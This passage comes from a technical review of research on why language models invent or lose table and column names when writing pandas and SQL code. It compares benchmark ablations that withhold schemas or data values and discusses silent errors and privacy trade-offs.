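| Wrong use of the table's schema | 22% |
| Undefined function or method | 16% |
| Syntax error | 8% |
| Other | 9% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the undefined variables to the model's failure to track data through the code. In the terms of the previous section, they treat these names as lost, but some may have been absent. The researchers selected problems whose solution variables appeared in the previous five cells, but they put only three cells in the prompt. A variable that appeared only in the fourth or fifth cell back was therefore missing from JuPyT5's prompt.

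This may also be why variables caused the most crashes in ExeDS and columns the most in ARCADE, where the prompt often held more of the notebook. Yin and colleagues found that extra cells reduce `NameError`, which fits that explanation. But the benchmarks also differed in models and problems, so the explanation remains a guess.

The schema errors in ExeDS are harder to attribute to missing column lists, since the prompt included them. But the category includes `ValueError` and `IndexError`, which can occur when every column name is right, so invented columns caused at most 22% of crashes.

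### Why the columns of a derived table are hard to infer

A column description taken from a file becomes outdated as soon as the code changes the table. Yin and colleagues left derived tables out of the descriptions because prompts were short, and they suspect that PaChiNCo could not always work out those tables' columns from the code. The difficulty of working them out depends on the operation.

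For some operations, the code alone shows how the column names change. After `rename(columns={"dur": "ride_min"})`, the table has `ride_min` and lacks `dur`, whatever the data contain. A program can track such changes without running the code. *Inferring the Shape of Data Frames in R Programs using Abstract Interpretation* (2026) gives the example of an R script that creates a table with the columns `id`, `age` and `score`, later drops `score`, and on its last line tries to compute the mean of `score`. The paper's method tracks the set of possible column names from step to step and reports that `score` cannot exist at the last line.

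Other operations depend on the type of data in each column. One ARCADE request was for average shipping fees by state. PaChiNCo grouped the table by `ship_state`, added up each group and then selected `shipping_fee`. That column existed in the original table, but it held text, so pandas left it out of the grouped sums and selecting it raised a `KeyError`. The reference solution converts the fees to numbers before grouping. Predicting the failure from the code requires knowing both the column's type and how pandas treats text in a grouped sum.

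In some cases the new column names are values in the data. Another request was for a matrix of average ticket prices between cities. The reference code groups flights by ticket class, city of origin and destination, then turns each destination into a column. The result has columns called `Bangalore`, `Chennai`, `Delhi`, `Hyderabad`, `Kolkata` and `Mumbai`, none of which appear in the code or the original list of columns. If the analyst did the same with the bicycle data, the new table would have one column for each destination station, and a single sample value for `end_stn` would show only one of those column names.

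Grouping combines several of these difficulties. It can move a column into the row labels, drop others and create new ones, depending on the options in the code. In the bicycle session, the analyst named the new column with `med_min=`, so a careful reader can find the name. If the analyst had computed several statistics at once without naming them, pandas would have built the column names by its own rules, and the model would also have needed those rules to predict the names.

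These mistakes also compound, because a model that misjudges the columns after one step will often write the wrong name in the next, even if it understands that next step. Printing the latest table's columns removes the need to infer them step by step. Yin and colleagues expected that describing intermediate variables would improve results further, but left testing this to later work. A later section covers experiments that put such summaries of live variables into the prompt.

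### Columns lost along a pipeline

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also lost track of columns as tables changed. In *Text-to-Pipeline*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) created about 18,000 tasks in which a model prepares a table through a chain of operations, such as filtering, joining and grouping. The chains average just over four operations, with a maximum of eight. The model writes them in a small language made for the benchmark, which a compiler turns into pandas code.

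The prompt gave the names and types of the input columns and ten sample rows, much more than ARCADE's single value per column. Even with this description of the starting table, 16.7% of GPT-4o's errors were references to wrong columns or positions. Ge and colleagues say that the model often made these errors by using the table's old columns after a rename, a selection or a join.

Type errors, such as attempts to aggregate non-numeric columns, were nearly three times as common, at 48.7%. Another 27.2% were semantic errors, such as missing or invented steps. These are shares of GPT-4o's errors, not of all its answers, so they don't show how often it wrote a wrong column. The researchers also didn't run a version without the list of input columns, which would have shown how many errors the list prevented.

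The compiler in this benchmark handles column changes with explicit rules. If *S* is the current set of column names and types and *o* is the next operation, a rule δ gives the new set:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*o*ₜ, *S*ₜ).

The compiler can then check each column reference against the set for that step, not the set for the original file. A language model writing the whole chain at once has to keep track of the current set without a written record of *S*. If it sometimes uses the list in the prompt instead, we would expect column errors after a rename or selection.

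Ge and colleagues also built an agent that runs one operation at a time and looks at the resulting table before choosing the next. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 76.2% of tasks. The paper gives conflicting scores for GPT-4o without the agent, so the size of any gain is unclear. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller 2024 model, scored about 63% both with the agent and when it wrote the whole chain at once, though the two tests appear to have used samples of different sizes, judging by the percentages. Access to the true columns may therefore barely help a model that makes many other mistakes.

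Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, tested two newer models on 300 data-processing tasks. GPT-4.1 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) received a written description of each task and had to produce a complete Python program. A task counted as solved only if all three of a model's attempts passed. GPT-4.1 solved 202 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 187. Harikumar sorted GPT-4.1's 98 failures by their approximate causes:

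| Cause of failure, GPT-4.1 | Share of 98 failures |
|---|---|
| Gave an output column the wrong name | 45% |
| Expected columns that the data did not have | 20% |
| Used outdated library calls | 15% |
| Imported missing modules or misused real functions | 12% |
| Changed variable names between steps | 8% |

The largest group does not fit the narrow definition of an invented name, because the code created the column rather than referring to one that didn't exist. The model had to count rows and save the result in a column called `count`, but it chose a name such as `frequency` or `occurrences`. ARCADE's scoring ignores the names of output columns, so it would have accepted the same answer.

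The 20% of failures caused by absent columns, roughly 20 of the 300 tasks, are more relevant here. In Harikumar's example, the program required a column called `OrderID` that the file did not contain. Some of these programs failed because the model had added a check for columns it assumed would be there. On schema-validation tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly wrote checks that rejected the real data. Harikumar gives no percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, so the two models' rates of invented columns cannot be compared.

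Variable names that changed between steps caused only about eight failures. These failures are a clear case of lost information, because the model had written the correct name a few lines earlier.

Harikumar's own system solved 278 of the tasks. A model chooses from 25 prewritten operations and fills in their settings, and ordinary code then assembles the program. The model therefore cannot invent a function, and the prewritten code generally works with whatever columns it finds in the data. The comparison favours the system because Harikumar designed the tasks around its library of operations. The system also changes how the program is written without changing what the model knows about the data, so the result does not show how many of GPT-4.1's failures a column list would have prevented.

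### Newer models without the notebook

No published experiment appears to have repeated Yin and colleagues' two removals on a model released in 2026. A newer model should overlook fewer names that are in the prompt and work out more of a table's columns from the code. But part of the old result will probably hold, because a model can't read a column name that is only in the analyst's file, and GPT-5.5 still guessed at many unanswerable questions in Liu and colleagues' terminal test.

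*CITBench* (Nan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,296 table-processing tasks, some spread over several turns of conversation. Performance fell when the simulated user gave vague instructions, corrected an earlier mistake or changed the order of steps. The researchers varied the user's requests without withholding the session's tables or earlier turns.

The most similar experiment that withholds information from a 2026 model uses research data. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build simple baselines for nine tasks from published studies. Researchers compare more elaborate methods against such baselines. When the model had the full text of each study's paper and all the data, the median score for baseline strength was 0.88. Removing the paper's text lowered the score only to 0.82 or 0.83, which was not a statistically significant difference,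 while removing the training data lowered it to 0.17.

The data helped this model far more than the prose describing them. But the score measures prediction, and a model without training rows has nothing to learn a pattern from, even if it has every column name. The result therefore cannot show how much of the drop in score, if any, came from invented names.

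## Withholding parts of a table: the CoCoNote experiment

ARCADE did not establish whether the model needed the column names or the sample values beside them. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the two separately in *Contextualized Data-Wrangling Code Generation in Computational Notebooks*. Their dataset, CoCoNote, covers data wrangling, which is cleaning and reshaping a table for use in a chart, statistic or model.

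### Replaying notebooks to record the tables

A saved notebook usually shows only a few rows of a table, so the researchers had to recreate the tables by running the code. They collected notebooks from GitHub that load a file with `pd.read_csv`, downloaded the files, and looked for places where the analyst displays a table, changes it and displays it again. The code between the two displays was the answer a model had to write. The researchers then ran each notebook from top to bottom and recorded the table just before and after that code. They discarded notebooks that crashed or spent more than 300 seconds on one cell. This left 58,221 examples: 54,567 for training models, 2,000 for checking them during development and 1,654 for the final test.

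Suppose the second cell of the bicycle session had ended by displaying `trips` again. The task would be to write the code that renames the column. The input table would have a column headed `dur`, and the output table would have the same numbers under `ride_min`.

The model receives earlier code and text from the notebook, any comments from inside the missing code, and the input and output tables, but no request such as "rename the duration column". It has to write code that turns the input table into the output table. The main score is execution accuracy, with the analyst's own code as the reference.

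### Names, values and code

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the removals on two models. One was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, with two solved examples in the prompt. The other was DataCoder, a small model with 305 million parameters that they trained on CoCoNote. DataCoder processes the tables separately from the code and text, so a wide table does not take up space needed for the code.

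| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 (2023) | DataCoder (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.1% | 42.2% |
| Everything except the data values | 34.5% | 38.2% |
| Everything except the tables' column names | 26.0% | 28.2% |
| Code and text, no tables | 22.6% | 22.4% |
| Both tables and code, no text | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| Both tables and text, no code | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Both tables, no code or text | 7.6% | 5.4% |

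Removing the column names lowered GPT-3.5's score by 14.1 percentage points, and removing the values lowered it by 5.6. The gap was similar when starting from the prompt without tables, where adding only the column names raised GPT-3.5's score by 11.9 points and adding only the values raised it by 3.4. For DataCoder, the gains were 15.8 and 5.8 points. The earlier code still mentioned some of the columns in all these conditions, so hiding every column name would probably lower scores more.

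Column names matter more than values because pandas code needs them for almost everything. `trips["ride_min"].median()` works whatever minutes the column holds. Only some steps, such as filtering rows or replacing one label with another, depend on particular values. Column names also help show what the analyst did. In the rename example, a model given only the headings can infer that `dur` became `ride_min`, but one given only the numbers can't, because they are the same in both tables.

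Values are also a poor guide to what a column means. Helwig (2026), in *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone*, asked language models to describe database columns and compared the answers with human-written documentation. In one control test, the model scored 0.752 with the column names visible and 0.074 with the names destroyed but the values intact. Without the names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a column of football players' heights as body weights in kilograms.

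The lowest scores came from prompts with tables but no code, because those prompts don't name the variables that hold the tables. A model can see that a table has a column called `ride_min` and still not know that the notebook calls the table `trips`. If it writes `df`, the code fails at once, even if every column name is right. It also can't tell which libraries the notebook has imported or how the analyst uses them. Adding the code raised GPT-3.5's score from 7.6% to 34.9%, while adding the text instead raised it only to 10.4%, possibly because analysts often write no comments. In ARCADE, too, earlier cells mattered more than the column description.

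However, the researchers chose the code for CoCoNote's prompts by checking which variables the correct answer used and including the earlier lines that define them. An assistant could not choose code this well, because it does not know in advance which variables the answer will need.

Models may also do poorly because their training data includes few tables from running notebooks. Huang and colleagues attribute this shortage to the fact that notebooks do not usually save them. After training on CoCoNote, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder (2024) scored 50.5%, whereas the 33-billion version scored 37.3% with two solved examples in its prompt. The smaller model's higher score may come partly from learning the style of the task and not from reading tables better.

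### The smoker column

One example from the paper shows what kind of mistake follows each removal. A comment in the notebook reads "Convert the data in the smoker column to an indicator variable". An indicator variable stores a yes-or-no fact as a number or flag. With the full prompt, DataCoder wrote correct code. (The comment calls the column "smoker", but the paper's discussion gives the key as `smoke`.)

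| Removed from the prompt | DataCoder's mistake | What that kind of mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Column names | `Smoke` instead of `smoke` | `KeyError` when the code reads the column |
| Data values | Looks for "M", although the column holds "Yes" and "No" | Usually runs and gives a wrong result |
| Input table | Makes up the value to convert | Usually runs and gives a wrong result |
| Output table | Calls the result `is_smoker` instead of `smoke` | Runs, but the table does not match the reference |

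Only `Smoke` is an invented name in the narrow sense. Python is case-sensitive, so one letter in the wrong case is enough to cause a crash.

The made-up value is more dangerous. If the code tests whether each entry equals "M", pandas finds no match and marks everybody as a non-smoker, without an error. The same could happen in the bicycle session if the assistant filtered `start_stn` for "Canal Street" when the file has "Canal St". The analyst would get an empty table and might conclude that nobody had started a ride there. So if a prompt gives column names but no values, the code may run and return a wrong result where it would otherwise have stopped with an error.

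`is_smoker` is a reasonable name for the new column. It counts as a failure only because the original notebook used a different name.

### What the output table gives away

CoCoNote supplied both the input table and the output table, which the code is supposed to produce. An analyst asking for help has only the input table. When Huang and colleagues added only the input table to the code and text, GPT-3.5's score rose from 22.6% to 25.0% and DataCoder's from 22.4% to 23.8%. Adding only the output table raised the scores to 29.4% and 34.5%.

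CoCoNote has no request, so without the output table a model often can't tell what the analyst wants. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an assistant gains almost nothing from seeing the columns of the current table. People have the same difficulty. Three students and two data scientists judged whether 50 of the test examples contained enough information to write the code. They said yes for 34% with code and text, 40% with the input table added, 42% with the output table added instead, and 76% with both tables. If about a quarter of the examples are unsolvable even with both tables, GPT-4's score of roughly 51% (2023) is better than it looks.

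The 14-point loss from hiding column names therefore has two sources. Some of the hidden names belonged to existing columns, and without them a model may invent a column. Others belonged to columns the code was meant to create, and without them a model may not know what to do or what to call the result. In an ordinary session, the names of new columns come from the user's request, if at all. Wrong names for new columns were the largest group of GPT-4.1's failures in Harikumar's test, and CoCoNote's output table would have supplied the right ones. The experiment is good evidence that names matter more than values, but it doesn't show how many points a list of existing columns would add when a user types a request.

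The paper also does not break the failures down by type of error, so readers can't tell from its scores how many answers failed because of invented names. An answer could fail for reasons unrelated to the data. For example, the researchers ran everything in Python 3.6, released in 2016, so code that used a newer feature would fail even if all its column names were correct.

### Sending names without values

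Some systems withhold a table's values to keep medical records or customer accounts from the company that runs the model. In *DataFrame QA* (2024), Ye, Du and Wang tested a version of this approach with plain-language requests and no output table. Their prompt gave the column names, the data types and the question. The model wrote pandas code, and a separate program ran it on the data.

GPT-4 (2023) correctly answered 85.5% of the questions in WikiSQL, a set of 15,878 questions about tables, and 97.2% of those in a new set of 547 questions about 11 public datasets. Both sets suit the method. In WikiSQL, 71% of the questions only require looking something up. GPT-4 itself wrote the questions in the new set, and the researchers removed any that could not be answered from the column names alone. For WikiSQL, they also converted the tables and questions to lower case and told the models so, which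 removed the need to guess how a name was spelled in the data.

Still, the scores show that models can do many simple analyses without seeing any rows. In one of the remaining errors, CodeLlama-7B (2023) wrote `df['Age'].mode()` when asked for the most common age of abalone, a type of shellfish. The prompt listed every column, and `Age` was not among them. The table did have a `Rings` column, and people estimate an abalone's age by counting the rings in its shell. Listing the column names doesn't always stop a model from inventing one, because the model also has to recognize which name fits the question.

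In a table about heart disease, GPT-4 needed to group patients by the severity of the disease. It chose `ca`, which counts major blood vessels, instead of `num`, which holds the diagnosis. The code still ran because both columns exist. In another table, it assumed that `Date` held full dates, but the column held only a month and a day as text. In all three examples, GPT-4 wrote correct code when given a line or two about the columns.

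The larger CodeLlama models also failed to follow an instruction in the prompt. It specified that all text was in lower case, but the models kept capitalizing people's names, as in `'Terrence Ross'`, because patterns learned in training overrode the instruction. Ye and colleagues counted 2,368 such errors for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1,175 for the 34-billion one, compared with 175 for the smallest.

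### Descriptions and sample values for newer models

Given how well those short notes worked, one might expect richer descriptions to help in general. On recent models and readable column names, they barely do. Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD-Persona*, gave nine models about 1,500 data questions and had them write pandas code with three levels of detail:

| Information about the data | Correct pandas answers, average of nine models |
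|---|---|
| Table and column names, types and constraints | 60.8% |
| Names and types with statistics, example values and existing descriptions | 60.2% |
| The same, with missing descriptions written by GPT-5.2 | 60.4% |

The effect was positive for some models and negative for others. Hill and colleagues suggest that the column names were already clear enough for a description to add little, and that these public databases may have been in the models' training data. They did not test a condition without column names, so the result applies only to adding information to prompts that already include them.

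The wording of the request mattered far more. Pandas answers were correct 76.6% of the time when the request named the tables and columns, and 49.4% of the time when it used everyday business language. The detailed requests were also about four times as long and specified filters and the form of the output, so the 27-point difference can't be attributed to column names alone.

The crash rates suggest that invented names cause few of the remaining failures. GPT-5.1 (2025) got 63.4% of its pandas answers right, and only 4.0% of all its answers raised an error. About nine in ten of its wrong answers therefore ran without an error, so invented columns can explain at most a small part of its failures. Qwen3-Coder-30B (2025), a smaller open model, had a crash rate of 20.5%.

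Descriptions are more useful when the column names are obscure. One database in this family of tests has a column called `A2`, and examples in *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) show that a model can learn what it holds from the comment "district_name" but not from the name alone. *FGTR* (2026) describes a system that finds the parts of a database relevant to a question. Removing its column explanations lowered the share of relevant items it found by 1.7 points on one benchmark and by 5 points on another that has many abbreviated names. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) cites an earlier study in which descriptions improved accuracy by more than 20% on columns with uninformative names. An analyst's `dur` and `billed_min` are probably somewhere between clear and obscure.

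A model that writes the descriptions can introduce errors. In *Team Anotheroption at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (2025), GPT-4o expanded the column name `ISI` in a table of forest fires to "Fire Spread Index" instead of "Initial Spread Index". If an assistant's software stored that description, the mistake would carry over into every later answer.

Huang and colleagues do not report how many rows a model needs, and later work suggests that the choice of values matters as well as the number. *Rethinking Schema Linking* (2025) compared ways of showing sample data to a model picking out the tables and columns relevant to a question. The model found 82.3% of the relevant tables and columns when given whole sample rows, 86.7% when given a list of sample values for each column, and 90.6% when repeated values were removed from the lists. In a printed row, the model has to match each value to its heading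 by position, and the first few rows often repeat the same entries. The test measured the choice of columns, not finished code, but it is a reason to prefer a short list of different values for each column over the first few rows of the table.

### What the model's operator learns

Each addition to the prompt also reveals more about the data to the model's operator. In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) describe a compromise. Their software sends the range of each numeric column, all the values of a text column if it has at most 50 different ones, and three examples from other text columns. For a table of 10,000 bird strikes on aircraft, this reduced 1.2 megabytes of data to a 4-kilobyte description that contained no complete row.

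Such a summary would have helped with the smoker column by listing "Yes" and "No". But as Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge, ranges and category lists are real data. The top of a salary range is somebody's salary, and a list of diagnoses in a small clinic's file could identify a patient to someone who knows the clinic.

Error messages can leak values too. When Python fails to convert a piece of text to a number, the error message includes that text, so an assistant that sends errors back to the model for repair may also send part of a record. Pawlak and colleagues' software returns syntax errors automatically but holds back logs and output from running code unless the application allows them. Running the model on the analyst's own computer avoids sending anything out. In Pawlak and colleagues' test, Qwen3 8B (2025) passed every task on a laptop, but there were only three, all on one small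 table.

*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) warns that even column names can be confidential in companies' private databases. *FACTS* (2025), which describes another system that keeps data values from the model, also accepts that column names and questions may reveal what the data are about. The risk is greater for derived tables whose column names come from the data. If a hospital analyst rearranges a table so that each patient has a column, software that sends the model only the column names will send it the list of patients.

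## Withholding a database schema: the Oracle experiment

Even when CoCoNote's prompts left out the tables, the earlier code still mentioned some of the columns. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, a 2026 paper by Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, studied SQL, the language for querying databases. In one condition, the model received a question but no table or column names.

The researchers wrote 500 questions about TPC-H, a standard database for comparing the speed of database products. It describes orders, customers, parts and suppliers in eight tables with 61 columns. Each column name starts with an abbreviation of its table's name, so the order date is `O_ORDERDATE` and the shipping date is `L_SHIPDATE`. GPT-4o-mini wrote a query for each question. The researchers ran the queries on a live Oracle database and compared the results with those of reference queries.

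| What GPT-4o-mini (2024) worked with | Failed to run | Ran, wrong result | Right result | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No schema | 488 | 1 | 11 | 2.2% |
| Handwritten list of tables and columns | 25 | 165 | 310 | 62.0% |
| Automatic lookup, first version | 25 | 183 | 292 | 58.4% |
| Automatic lookup, revised version | 13 | 174 | 313 | 62.6% |

The automatic system reads the column names from Oracle's catalogue, picks the tables that seem relevant and puts their columns in the prompt. It then checks the names in the finished query. It produced three more right answers than the handwritten list. The 95% confidence intervals, 57.8–66.0% for the list and 58.4–66.6% for the automatic system, overlap almost entirely, so the two are statistically indistinguishable. Nearly all of the 60-point gain therefore comes from telling the model the names.

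With the automatic system, nobody has to write the list or keep it up to date. But the system reads the catalogue only when its server starts, so if somebody renames a column later, it will send the old name until the next restart, much like the outdated table preview in the bicycle session.

### What the model invented

The researchers examined 50 of the 488 failed queries by hand. In 41, GPT-4o-mini had invented a table or column, such as a table called `ORDERS_SUMMARY`. Another seven used a real column on the wrong table. In the paper's example, the query selects `c_name`, a customer's name, from the table of order lines. The remaining two used syntax from another database product, such as `TOP` to limit the number of rows, where Oracle expects `FETCH FIRST`.

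None of the 50 failed because of faulty reasoning about the question, but the reasoning may still have been unsound. Oracle rejects a query with an unknown name before producing any result that could be wrong.

The researchers say the 12 queries that ran did so because the question happened to name a table. Some questions need little else. For example, a query that counts all orders can use `COUNT(*)` without naming a column.

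### Checking the names before the query runs

The system's checker calculates what the researchers call a hallucination index. This is the number of distinct column references that do not exist, divided by the number of distinct column references in the query. Suppose the model writes this query for each customer's total spending since the start of 1997:

```sql
SELECT C.C_NAME, SUM(O.O_TOTALPRICE)
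FROM CUSTOMER C
JOIN ORDERS O ON O.O_CUSTKEY = C.C_CUSTKEY
WHERE O.ORDERDATE >= DATE '1997-01-01'
GROUP BY C.C_NAME
```

The query uses `C` and `O` as aliases, or short names, for the `CUSTOMER` and `ORDERS` tables. The checker matches each alias to its table and looks up every reference in that table's column list. Of the five distinct references, only `O.ORDERDATE` does not exist, so the index is 1/5, or 0.2, and Oracle would reject the query with the error `ORA-00904: invalid identifier`.

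Before sending the query to Oracle, the checker tries to repair it. It joins the alias and the column name with an underscore, which gives `O_ORDERDATE`. That column exists, so the checker changes `O.ORDERDATE` to `O.O_ORDERDATE` without calling the model again. If the alias had been `ORD`, this step would have produced `ORD_ORDERDATE`, which doesn't exist. The checker would then have searched for a column ending in `_ORDERDATE` and found `O_ORDERDATE`.

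`O.ORDER_DATE` fails both tests because of its extra underscore. In such cases, the system sends the query back to the model with a list of the invalid references and the real columns of each table involved. The model can revise the query up to twice. A later section covers similar checkers for Python library calls.

Automatic corrections rescued 22 queries and retries rescued 15. Without those 37, the revised system would have scored 55.2%, well below the handwritten list, which the paper describes as a single prompt that needs no other components. The checker helped, but much of its benefit in this experiment may have come from making up for columns that the system's own table selection had left out.

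The rule about endings works well on TPC-H, where each column name has only one underscore and no two columns of a table share an ending, but it would be risky elsewhere. If the bicycle data were in a database and the model wrote `T.MIN`, both `ride_min` and `billed_min` would match, because the rule requires only that some column have that ending. Choosing `billed_min` would produce a wrong ranking instead of an error message.

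### From crashes to silent errors

With no schema, 11 of the 12 queries that ran were right. With the revised system, 487 ran, and 174 of them (36%) returned wrong results. The model answers far more questions correctly when it is given the column names, but an analyst who sees a result has more reason to doubt it.

The column names did not cause these mistakes. A query has to pass two tests, because its names must exist and its logic must be right. Let *n* be the share of queries that run and *c* the share of those that are right. Then

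right answers = *n* × *c*, and silent errors = *n* × (1 − *c*).

Supplying the names raised *n* from 2.4% to 97.4%, so more queries ran, whether their logic was right or wrong. *c* also fell, from 92% to 64%, probably because the few queries that ran without a schema answered easy questions. The revised system produced about 1.7 additional right answers for every additional silent error, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether anyone checks the results.

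Nearly all the silent errors came from the 300 questions that the researchers classed as complex. The revised system correctly answered 96% of the simple questions and 95% of the medium ones, but only 40.7% of the complex ones. The researchers estimate that 60–70% of the wrong results came from faulty grouping or totals, such as a missing column in the `GROUP BY` clause. Wrong joins and wrong or missing filters account for most of the rest.

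GPT-4o-mini also couldn't repair any of these 174 queries when told that they were wrong and given another attempt. In the experiment, the system had the reference results, so it could detect a mismatch and send the query back with a hint, such as the expected and actual numbers of rows. Unlike an invalid-column error, which identifies the faulty name, a wrong-result message leaves the model to find the fault itself. In ordinary use, there is no reference result to compare with.

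Leaving data values out of the prompt also causes silent errors, as happened with the smoker column in CoCoNote. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) describes queries that filtered for "clip" when the data contained "Clip". The queries ran but returned zeros or empty tables.

### How much the 60 points can prove

The experiment withheld both table names and column names, and the paper counts invented tables and invented columns together. This is like hiding a notebook's variables along with their columns, and ARCADE's results suggest that the variables matter a great deal. A condition that provided table names but not column names would have separated the two effects.

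The prompts may also have differed in more than the schema. The automatic system's prompt included rules for Oracle's dialect of SQL and an explanation of the column prefixes, while the model without a schema received only the question, according to the paper. Only two of the 50 sampled failures were dialect errors, which suggests the rules made little difference. But each failure went into only one category, so a query with an invented table and the wrong syntax might have counted only as an invention.

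The researchers wrote both the questions and the keywords that would select each table, and they revised the selection method after studying the first version's failures on those questions. This may make the revised system look better than it is, but it can't explain the success of the handwritten list, which involved no selection. The researchers tested only one model on one schema and ran each condition once.

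They argue that a model would not know TPC-H's column names because these do not appear in any collection of text for training SQL models. This is hard to believe of a general model, since the TPC-H specification is public and the paper itself describes the benchmark as widely used in database research. Seven of the 50 failed queries checked by hand also used real columns on the wrong tables. A model is unlikely to produce those names by chance, because every TPC-H column name has a prefix. GPT-4o-mini had either learned some of the names or worked them out from an instruction about prefixes.

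A more likely explanation for the 2.2% is that a question about orders and customers doesn't identify the database as TPC-H. The model may have learned `O_ORDERDATE` and still write `order_date`, which is a better guess for an unidentified sales database.

Newer models have memorized some public databases. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 questions from four public test sets with the name of the database but no schema. The model returned the right result for 79–95% of the questions and reproduced 48–92% of the reference queries word for word. These databases differ from TPC-H, but the result shows that a model can still use a schema it has memorized when the prompt leaves it out.

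There is some evidence that models have not memorised TPC-H in particular. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) tried to detect memorisation in Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and did not succeed, but notes that there is no reliable way to prove its absence. *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL* (2024) describes a test that would suit the claim about column names better, in which some of a database's column names are hidden and the model has to restore them.

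Repeating the Oracle experiment on a current model would require a private or renamed schema. Memon and colleagues renamed every table and column in one set of databases, but they let Claude Opus 5.5 inspect the databases, so it had little need to remember the names. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 72.3% with the original names to 72.9% with the new ones.

### Errors that remain when the names are known

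The researchers behind the Oracle study later tested larger models on larger databases. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *DRL*, used 1,000 questions about six business databases with 465 tables in total, and supplied schema information with each question. GPT-4o (2024) answered 52.9% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) 52.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) 52.1%. They sorted GPT-4o's failures by type:

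| Type of failure, GPT-4o (2024) | Number out of 471 |
|---|---|
| Wrong filter, join or other logic | 254 |
| Wrong order or number of rows | 68 |
| Returned the wrong columns | 64 |
| Referred to an invalid column | 47 |
| Other error when run | 38 |

Invalid columns thus affected about one question in twenty and caused a tenth of the failures. Any count of invented names, however, depends on the software between the model and the database. An earlier draft of the paper had reported no invalid columns, which the researchers traced to a fault in their scoring code. The code was meant to strip database names from the queries but also stripped table aliases. It turned `c.customer_id = o.customer_id` into `customer_id = customer_id`, which the database rejected as ambiguous. Before the researchers fixed the fault, only 56–60% of the queries in one sample ran, and the three models appeared to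 differ by 4 to 10 points.

Newer models also get many questions wrong when they have the complete schema. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested three newer models on a retail database with 25 tables. Each model had one attempt at each of the 99 scored questions. In a second condition, the prompt also included a semantic layer, here a short document explaining what the company's terms mean and how to calculate its measures.

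| Model (2026) | Schema only | Schema and business definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

Most of the errors that the definitions prevented produced no error message. The database records the stock of each product once a day, and models given only the schema often added up all the days, which made the stock look about a thousand times too large. When asked about "last quarter", they counted back from the current date, although the data ends in 2009.

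Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, and they deliberately included questions that depend on the database's conventions. An analyst who knew the data wrote the definitions. The gain of 17 to 23 points is therefore probably larger than a typical user would see. Hill and colleagues, whose experiment appears in the previous section, found almost no benefit from adding descriptions to columns that already had clear names. The two results are compatible because a description covers a column's contents, but the model may also need a rule about which of two sales tables to use, or a warning not to add up daily stock figures.

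Research on these errors often uses categories from Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Before Generation, Align it!*, which calls all of them hallucinations. Only some involve invented names. One example is `DIVIDE`, a function that the model made up to calculate a percentage. The most common category, with 49%, is the use of unnecessary columns, as when a query for the tallest player returns the player's height along with the name. Contradictions of the schema account for 30%. (The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

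Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, used these categories to see when errors first appear. They broke 500 database questions into 1,384 steps of increasing difficulty. In TPC-H terms, the steps might ask for all orders, then those placed in 1997, then the ten largest of those. They tested five models from 2023 to 2025 and supplied the schema each time. The most common errors were contradictions of the schema and unnecessary clauses, such as an extra `GROUP BY`.

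For most categories, a model that made an error in an early step was more likely to make the same kind of error in the final query. Unnecessary clauses, however, often appeared only in the final query. When the prompt included the model's earlier questions and answers, the final query was less likely to contain new kinds of error but more likely to repeat old ones. Average accuracy hardly changed, falling from 38.3% to 37.6%. This is relevant to notebooks, where an assistant reads its own earlier cells. The ARCADE researchers avoided the problem by putting correct solutions in those cells.

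Moore and colleagues assigned the categories with automatic rules, so the first category is a poor measure of invented names. It includes unknown tables and columns, but also some harmless patterns such as selecting every column with `table.*`. Their accuracy figures are still a useful check on the Oracle study. GPT-4o-mini scored only 32.8% on their final questions with the schema in the prompt, about half its score on TPC-H. The 62% therefore doesn't predict how accurate a model will be on other databases when given a column list.

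### Sending the whole schema or part of it

TPC-H's 61 columns fit easily into a prompt, but company databases can have thousands. Many systems therefore select the tables and columns that seem relevant to each question, a step called schema linking. A shorter prompt costs less and contains fewer distractions, but the selection may leave out a column that the query needs.

Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *The Death of Schema Linking?*, measured this trade-off on BIRD, a large collection of questions about real databases. They compared the full schema with four ways of selecting columns, in which GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini did the choosing:

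| Method of selection | Irrelevant share of the columns sent | Questions that kept every needed column |
|---|---|---|
| None (full schema) | 94.6% | 100% |
| Judge each column separately and match keywords | 82.1% | 90.4% |
| Judge each column separately | 67.2% | 88.8% |
| Choose tables, then columns, and match keywords | 19.9% | 83.0% |
| Choose tables, then columns | 9.8% | 77.4% |

The tightest selection removed nearly all the clutter, but it left 23% of the questions without a column they needed. For those questions, the model lacks at least one name, as GPT-4o-mini did without a schema. It may invent the missing column and cause an error, or it may substitute one that the selection kept, such as `L_SHIPDATE` for `O_ORDERDATE`, and return a wrong result without an error.

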